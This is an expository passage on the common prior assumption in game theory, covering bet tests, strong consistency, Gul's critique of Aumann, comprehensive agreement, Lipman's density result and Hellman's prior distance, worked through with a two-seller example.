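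A player can also lack some higher-order beliefs if the charges are defined on a limited collection of events. In the supplement to *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, Hellman and Pintér describe a player who has beliefs only about finite sets of the other player's types and their complements. The types that give a certain event positive probability are the even-numbered ones, and the set of these types is neither finite nor the complement of a finite set. The player therefore has no belief about whether the other player gives the event positive probability. The bet test still works in this space, because it uses only expected payoffs.

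### Acceptable bets without a prior to match

Morris's theorem on acceptable bets relies on full support, which is hard to define in an infinite space, where every type may have probability zero. The February 2026 version of *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* therefore starts from the bets and looks for a matching condition on beliefs.

The four-state example shows where the condition comes from. In the consistent version, the common prior is both 0.6 times Anna's low-cost type plus 0.4 times her high-cost type, and half of each of Ben's types. Solving for Anna's low-cost type gives

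A_low = (0.5 B_low + 0.5 B_high − 0.4 A_high) / 0.6.

We can write each of a seller's types as a positive combination of the other seller's types minus a positive combination of the seller's own remaining types. We can divide by a type's weight because full support makes that weight positive.

Hellman and Pintér call beliefs strongly consistent if every type of every agent has such an expression or is a limit of such expressions. This definition does not involve a common prior, whereas Lehrer and Samet use the same phrase to mean that one exists. With more than two agents, Hellman and Pintér's definition covers every finite group of them and uses a similar combination of the others' priors.

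This rules out acceptable bets between Anna and Ben. Suppose one of Anna's types strictly expects to gain from such a bet. Ben never expects a loss, so Anna's expected payoff is at most zero under each of his types. Her other types don't expect a loss either, so subtracting their expectations can't raise the total. Every expression of the required form therefore gives her an expected payoff of at most zero, and so does any limit of such expressions. This contradicts the first type's positive expected gain. Hellman and Pintér also prove the converse, so an acceptable bet exists exactly when beliefs are not strongly consistent. The equivalence holds for both ordinary probability distributions and charges.

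They then ask whether the agents' common priors could express the same condition. Two examples show that these priors can't. In both, a state consists of a message count and a real number x between 0 and 1. Anna and Ben always know x, so the space contains a separate line of messages for every x. The only events are the countable sets of states and their complements.

The beliefs on every line follow Feinberg's pattern in one example and are even splits in the other. Each line is countable and has no common prior of its own, so a common prior of the whole space must give every line probability zero. The only distribution that does this gives probability zero to every countable set and probability one to every set with a countable complement. It is countably additive, so it is an ordinary probability measure. It is a common prior in both examples, and neither example has an agreeable bet.

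With the even splits, however, there is an acceptable bet. On the line for x = 0, Ben pays Anna 1 in every even state and Anna pays Ben 1 in every odd state. On all other lines, nobody pays. Anna gains 1 when x = 0 and no message has been sent, and in every other case both expect zero.

With Feinberg's pattern, no acceptable bet exists. If anyone expected a strict gain on some line, the payments further along it would have to double from block to block to make up for the falling weights, so the bet couldn't be bounded.

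The agents therefore share the same set of priors in both examples, but their beliefs are strongly consistent only in Feinberg's, so no shared probability measure or set of measures can distinguish the two cases. Hellman and Pintér conclude that strong consistency depends on how the agents' sets of priors lie relative to each other, not on what the sets have in common. They prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior.

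Improper priors distinguish these two examples because the weights on each line tend to zero in one and stay constant in the other. But this comparison is made line by line, and nobody has a general rule for determining every kind of consistency from an improper prior.

The table lists what each test can establish outside finite spaces.

| Test | Kind of space | Result | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
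| Ratios around cycles | Countable, one component, positive types | All ratios are one exactly when a common improper prior exists; it yields a common prior if its total is finite | Hellman |
| Bounded agreeable bet | Countable | A common prior rules it out; the lack of even an improper prior guarantees it; otherwise it may or may not exist | Hellman |
| Bounded agreeable bet | Countable, one agent with finitely many cells | Exists exactly when there is no common prior | Hellman |
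| Unbounded agreeable bet | One infinite component, finite cells, positive types | Always exists, even with a common prior | Lehrer and Samet |
| Bounded bet with gains above a fixed amount | Countable | Exists exactly when, for some ε > 0, no distribution is within ε of every agent's priors | Lehrer and Samet |
| Iterated expectations | Countable, one component, positive types | The same non-zero limit for all repeating orders exactly when a common prior exists | Hellman |
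| Continuous agreeable bet | Compact, with continuous types | Exists exactly when there is no common prior | Feinberg |
| Running averages of iterated expectations | Compact metric, one component, with Hellman's conditions on types | The same limit for all repeating orders exactly when a common prior exists | Hellman |
| Bounded bet with gains above a fixed amount | Any, with charges as priors | Exists exactly when there is no common prior | Hellman and Pintér |
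| Bounded acceptable bet | Any | Exists exactly when beliefs are not strongly consistent; the shared priors don't settle this | Hellman and Pintér |

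## What passing or failing the test shows

In the consistent version, Anna and Ben's beliefs pass every test, so a common prior could have produced them, but it doesn't follow that one did. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* gives an example with five states. One agent has the cells {1,2,3} and {4,5}, the other has {1,2} and {3,4,5}, and each considers the states within a cell equally likely. Both could have started from the uniform distribution. But the first agent could also have started from (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4), and would now hold the same beliefs and accept the same bets.

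We cannot distinguish these two histories using only the agents' present beliefs, so we need information from outside the type space to find out whether a common prior describes a real earlier stage. For example, bidders for an oil field may all have known the same things about it before each took a sample. But if the sellers have always known their own costs, there was no such stage, and the common prior can only summarise what they believe now. Economists disagree about whether a common prior means anything in that case.

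### Gul's objection

The dispute concerns a theorem Aumann published in 1987, in which the states include the players' own actions. If the players have a common prior and are rational at every state, their actions form a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of actions in which no player who is told only her own action wants to play a different one. Aumann presented this equilibrium as an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view, on which people assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about.

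In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) argues that the theorem doesn't support this claim, however we read the model. If the states are only a way to write down belief hierarchies, the prior stage is "meaningless", so we can't interpret either the common prior assumption or the theorem's conclusion. If the prior stage was real, Gul considers the theory distinctly non-Bayesian, and it is also doubtful that the players had the same beliefs at that stage, or any beliefs about their own future actions.

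Dekel and Gul illustrate the problem in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* with a model that has the same cells as the sellers' example. Suppose the true state is 1, so both sellers have low costs. Anna considers states 1 and 2 possible, and Ben considers states 1 and 3 possible, so both know that the state isn't 4. The model includes state 4 only because each seller thinks the other might have high costs and so be unable to rule out state 4. Yet the common prior gives this state probability 0.3.

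The two versions of the example differ only in what Ben would believe if his costs were high, and at state 1 he knows that they are low. Whether the sellers have a common prior therefore depends on a belief that neither of them holds, but that Anna thinks Ben might hold.

Dekel and Gul also point out that a state space built from belief hierarchies includes only the probabilities agents hold given their information. We can't easily find a prior by asking Anna how she would bet if she didn't know her own costs, because she does know them.

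In his 1998 reply to Gul, Aumann defended the common prior assumption as expressing the idea that people's probabilities should differ only if their information does. Dekel and Gul had already objected to his similar argument that people with identical information would have identical beliefs. In the cell {1,3}, Ben doesn't know whether Anna's costs are low or high. Anna could never have exactly this information, because she always knows her own costs. To ask what she would believe if she had it, we would have to imagine a different Anna.

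Hédoin (*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, 2016) also finds Aumann's defence purely formal, and proposes reinterpreting the common prior assumption as a claim that the players reason symmetrically.

The objection does not apply to every use of a type space. Dekel and Gul accept assumptions that concern only the actual state, such as common knowledge of rationality. The other states then serve only to describe what people believe about one another. If we could also state the common prior assumption in terms of the actual state alone, we would not need a prior stage to say what it means.

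### Agreement about everything that is common knowledge

Bonanno and Nehring start with the case where everyone's beliefs are common knowledge. A common prior then exists exactly when the beliefs are identical. When people have private information, we can't expect their beliefs to be identical, but we can still require them to agree on every aspect of their beliefs that is common knowledge.

An aspect could be the probability of an event, the expected value of an asset, or the set of actions that would be best given the beliefs. In general, Bonanno and Nehring allow any rule f that assigns a value to each probability distribution, as long as it meets one condition:

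if f(p) = f(q) = x, then f also has the value x for every weighted average of p and q.

This condition excludes differences that result only from information. Suppose two states are equally likely, and Ben can tell them apart but Anna can't. Let f measure how far a person's probability for the first state is from 1/2. It is common knowledge that f is 0 for Anna and 1/2 for Ben, but these values differ only because Ben knows more. The rule f violates the condition because it has the same value for certainty of either state but a different value for an even mixture of the two.

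Two people are in comprehensive agreement if there is no permitted f for which it is common knowledge that f has different values for them. Bonanno and Nehring prove that this is equivalent to the existence of a local common prior, which they define relative to the true state. A common prior implies agreement because each person's priors are averages of their types. If f has the value x for all of Anna's types and a different value y for all of Ben's, the condition gives it the value x for all of her priors and y for all of his, so no distribution can be a prior for both. Conversely, if they have no common prior, a plane between the two sets of priors provides a suitable yes-or-no question, such as whether the asset from the bet test is worth at least 53. In the inconsistent version, Anna always answers yes and Ben always answers no.

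Bonanno and Nehring quote an earlier draft in which Gul complained that "we do not know what it is that we would be accepting" if we accepted the common prior assumption. Their theorem answers this complaint for two people, since comprehensive agreement is a property of the beliefs people hold now.

Bonanno and Nehring also apply comprehensive agreement to the beliefs of one person at several dates. This person may forget things and so may have no single prior to update. Comprehensive agreement then rules out a change of belief that the person can foresee with certainty at every date. Bonanno and Nehring regard this as a generalisation of the reflection principle.

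Gul could still answer that the theorem explains the assumption without giving anyone a reason to accept it. Aumann's reason was that people with the same information should have the same beliefs, which again requires imagining an Anna who doesn't know her own costs. The interpretation is also less clear with three or more people, because each may be evaluating a different quantity when they bet. Bonanno and Nehring concede that the absence of agreeable bets is then no longer a matter of equal beliefs and may be impossible to explain without a prior stage.

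A local common prior may also give the actual state probability zero, as in the example of the misspelled name. To exclude this, Bonanno and Nehring require that nobody has false beliefs and that this is commonly believed. Together with comprehensive agreement, these two requirements are equivalent to a common prior that gives the actual state positive probability. This stronger property also depends on how people's beliefs relate to the facts.

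### Bets and the beliefs of an outsider

One could instead interpret a common prior as the absence of agreeable bets. This interpretation covers any number of people and the compact spaces in Heifetz's 2006 proof. It is less convincing for infinite spaces, because adding the state ∞ to the line of messages creates a common prior without changing what anyone believes after a finite number of messages. The conjecture that Heifetz based on improper priors also fails when there is a continuum of states. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* describes agents who couldn't agree to trade before receiving their information but agree to trade afterwards.

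*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* argues that posteriors come before priors, the reverse of the usual order. It takes the agents' present beliefs as given and asks which distributions should count as priors for them. For a single agent, it imagines trade with an uninformed person who holds the same belief p in every state. The distribution p is a money pump if there is a bet on which the agent never expects a loss but whose expected value under p is negative, so that the uninformed person would want to take the other side. A distribution is a prior for the agent exactly when it isn't a money pump.

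For example, suppose an agent has the cells {1,2} and {3}, and gives states 1 and 2 probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the first cell. Then p = (0.1, 0, 0.9) is not a prior for the agent, even though it gives every event a probability between the lowest and the highest that the agent might give it. A bet that pays the agent −1 in state 1, 9 in state 2 and nothing in state 3 shows this. The agent expects to break even in both cells, while the uninformed person, using p, expects to gain 0.1 from the other side of the bet.

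This gives the sellers' common prior a meaning in the present. In the consistent version, (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) is the only belief an uninformed outsider could hold now such that neither seller would take the other side of a bet the outsider expects to win. No such belief exists in the inconsistent version.

The outsider need not have existed before the sellers learned their costs. Gul could reply that she is still imaginary, and that the sellers have no reason to care what she would believe. The definition also becomes less definite with several agents. The paper distinguishes three kinds each of common prior, trade and money pump, and leaves the choice between them to the modeller.

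### How much finitely many levels of belief can reveal

A type space describes an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, but we could ask real people about only finitely many levels. Lipman proves that we could learn very little from their answers about whether they have a common prior.

In his example, two people have no private information and disagree about an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. Anna gives the low value probability 2/3, and Ben gives it 1/3. Their beliefs are common knowledge, so they have no common prior. Anna expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and Ben expects 5/3, so both would be happy for her to sell it to him for 3/2.

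Lipman replaces each of the two states with several copies. With four copies of each, we can call the states L1 to L4, where the value is low, and H1 to H4, where it is high. The common prior gives all eight states the same probability, and the agents have these cells:

| Agent | Cells | Probability of the low value |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4} | 2/3, 2/3, 0 |
| Ben | {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4} | 1/3, 1/3, 1 |

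Suppose the true state is L1. Anna gives the low value probability 2/3 and Ben gives it 1/3, as before. Anna considers L1, L2 and H1 possible, and Ben's probability is 1/3 in all of them, so she is certain of his belief. He is likewise certain of hers. The first two levels of belief are therefore the same as in the original example.

The third level differs because Anna can't rule out L2, where Ben would think that the state might be H3 or H4. In those states, Anna would know that the asset is worth 2 and would refuse to sell it for 3/2. So in L1 both people want to trade and know that the other does too, but Anna isn't certain that Ben knows she wants to. Each time we double the number of copies, we can match one more level of the original beliefs, but we can never match all of them, because the complete hierarchy determines whether a common prior exists.

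The construction works for any beliefs in a finite space if it is common knowledge that whenever anyone gives an event probability zero, everyone does. If Anna is certain that the value is low and that Ben gives the low value probability zero, two levels of beliefs are enough to rule out a common prior with full support. Without such a conflict over what is possible, no finite number of levels can show that people lack a common prior.

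This is compatible with the iterated expectations test, where five answers were enough to show that the sellers' beliefs are inconsistent. There we had the whole type space, and the model made it common knowledge that neither seller could have any other type, so we knew that the later answers would be averages of the same two numbers. In Lipman's larger space, the unusual types at the edge account for the difference, and they affect only the higher levels of belief.

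Lipman concludes that hierarchies with a common prior are dense in the space of all belief hierarchies, so some are arbitrarily close to any given hierarchy. Yet common priors are rare if we hold the partitions fixed. Lipman (1995), in *Approximately Common Priors*, explains that the two results differ in which changes they allow and what they count as close. With fixed partitions, we can change only the probabilities, and almost any change breaks a cycle equation. Lipman's construction instead adds new states and cells, and counts two hierarchies as close if their beliefs are close up to some high level. A dense set can also be negligible in other senses, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers.

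Lipman acknowledges that this way of measuring closeness has drawbacks. In his example, two hierarchies can be as close as we like even though the gains from trade are common knowledge in only one of them. The result still makes it harder to separate differences in belief from differences in information, because private information can produce the same beliefs as a pure difference of opinion up to any finite level.

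### States that include the agents' own choices

So far, the sellers have been uncertain only about facts they don't control. Game theorists also use common priors when players are uncertain about one another's actions, as in Aumann's theorem. *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty* (Guarino and Tsakas, 2021) shows that passing the test is not enough in that case.

Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a high or a low price, and each thinks that the other is equally likely to choose either. Each has only one type, which specifies a belief about the other's choice but not about the seller's own. Many common priors fit these beliefs:

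| | Ben chooses high | Ben chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| Anna chooses high | 1/2 − ε | ε |
| Anna chooses low | ε | 1/2 − ε |

Here ε can be any number from 0 to 1/2. If ε = 0, the sellers always choose the same price under the prior, so Anna would have to be certain that Ben chooses the high price whenever she does. But she learns nothing about Ben from her own choice, and her type still assigns probability 1/2 to his choosing the high price.

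The economists Eddie Dekel and Marciano Siniscalchi therefore proposed an additional condition in 2015. Conditional on a player's type, the prior must give her the same beliefs about the other players whatever she chooses. In the example, only ε = 1/4 satisfies this condition.

Guarino and Tsakas found a way to test the condition using bets. They allow only bets whose expected payoff to each type is the same whatever action that type chooses, since other bets could change how the players act in the game. If a type space has a common prior, at least one of its common priors satisfies the condition if and only if the players have no mutually acceptable bet of this kind. All of its common priors satisfy the condition if and only if no such bet exists even after we add an outside observer.

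The choice of prior matters for Aumann's theorem, because some common priors of a type space may yield a correlated equilibrium while others don't. Hédoin gives an example of such an equilibrium in which two players each decide whether to yield or fight. The prior gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except both fighting. If Anna yields, she thinks Ben is equally likely to yield or fight, but if she fights, she is certain that he yields. These beliefs make sense if a mediator drew the outcome and told each player what to do, because Anna's instruction is then evidence about Ben's, but they are much harder to justify if she made the decision herself.

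### Harsanyi's response to inconsistency

If the test fails, the agents can't all have reached their present beliefs by conditioning the same prior. They may have started from different priors, or someone may have made a mistake in updating, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. Aumann mentions the second possibility when he discusses whether his agreement theorem counts as evidence against common priors. People who respect one another's opinions often disagree about probabilities, but they may also think the others have miscalculated.

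Harsanyi treated consistency as the default, on the grounds that differences in probabilities should come from differences in information. He also warned that an inconsistency may be spurious because the modeller has specified the game badly. The sellers' example shows how this could happen. Suppose that a high-cost Ben reads a report about Anna's costs, and that the sellers have this common prior:

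| Anna's costs | Ben's costs | What the report suggests about Anna | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No report | 0.40 |
| Low | High | Low costs | 0.15 |
| Low | High | High costs | 0.05 |
| High | Low | No report | 0.10 |
| High | High | Low costs | 0.15 |
| High | High | High costs | 0.15 |

A high-cost Ben then assigns probability 1/2 to Anna having low costs after one report and 1/4 after the other. Anna doesn't see the report, and her probabilities for Ben's costs are unchanged. If a modeller interviews Ben after the report that leads him to 1/2, and assumes he always assigns 1/2 when his costs are high, the resulting model is the inconsistent version. The sellers' actual beliefs are consistent, and the model is inconsistent only because it leaves out one of Ben's types.

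It is sensible to look for missing information before concluding that people have different priors. But Lipman's theorem makes the claim that information is missing almost impossible to refute. If people agree about what is possible, some richer model with a common prior always matches their beliefs up to any level we have checked. The existence of such a model isn't evidence that it is true, so a modeller who blames missing information should be able to say what the information is.

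Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, offers another argument for common priors. People can have beliefs about why they have the priors they do, which Hanson represents with "pre-priors". For an agent's prior to fit her pre-prior, she must believe that her prior would have been different only if the chances of the events had been different. She must also believe that variations in other people's priors are unrelated to those chances. If Anna and Ben have different priors, each must therefore think that their own prior is related to the chances in a way that the other's isn't. Hanson concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors, so people can have different priors only if they also disagree about the origins of those priors.

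### How far beliefs are from a common prior

Two agents can fail the test even if they disagree only slightly. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* measures how far they are from having a common prior. We choose one prior for each agent and add up the absolute differences between the probabilities the two priors give each state. The prior distance is half the smallest sum we can get this way. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 exactly when a common prior exists.

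We have already bounded the sellers' commonly known disagreements with one pair of priors, r for Anna and q for Ben, but any other pair also gives a bound. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna expects a quantity f to be α and Ben expects it to be β. The expectation of f under any prior x of Anna's must then be α, because it is an average of her types' expectations. Likewise, it is β under any prior y of Ben's. Therefore

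α − β = (x − y)f.

If f always lies between 0 and 1, this can't exceed half of the total absolute difference between x and y. The positive and negative differences cancel out, so each make up half of the total, and f can at most include all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. For r and q the total is 8/105, which gives the earlier bound of 4/105.

But r and q aren't the sellers' closest priors, so 4/105 is not Hellman's prior distance. The closest pair is

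- for Anna: (4/9, 2/9, 1/12, 1/4)
- for Ben: (4/9, 2/9, 1/9, 2/9).

These are the two distributions we found when we tried to solve for a common prior and the sellers' expressions matched only at states 1 and 2. They differ by 1/36 at each of states 3 and 4. The total difference is 1/18, so the prior distance is 1/36. The same argument as before gives

α − β = (f₄ − f₃)/36.

The commonly known expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1 can therefore differ by at most 1/36, or about 0.028. The asset from the bet test reaches this limit when its value is divided by 72. It is worth 0 in state 3 and 72 in state 4, and Anna's and Ben's expectations of its value differ by 72/36 = 2.

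Hellman states the general bound for quantities between −1 and 1. This range is twice as wide as the range from 0 to 1, so the expectations can differ by up to twice the prior distance. For the sellers, this is 1/18, which agrees with our result.

The distance also limits how much people can expect to gain from a bet. When Anna buys the asset for 53, her best and worst payoffs are 72 apart, and each seller always expects to gain 1. Hellman's theorem implies that no bet with the same range of payoffs can give both of them an expected gain of more than 1 at every state. A fee of more than 1 each would therefore stop them from agreeing to any such bet. That fee can be less than 1.5 per cent of the range of payoffs, even though the ratio around the sellers' cycle, 1.5, looks far from consistent.

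These limits apply only to disagreements that are common knowledge. Even in the consistent version, Ben can assign probability 4/5 to Anna's costs being low when she knows they are high.

More information can't increase the prior distance. If one of an agent's cells splits and her old type there is an average of her new types, she keeps all her old priors and may gain new ones, so the two agents' sets of priors can't move farther apart. In the inconsistent version, for example, the distance falls from 1/36 to zero if a high-cost Ben learns Anna's costs.
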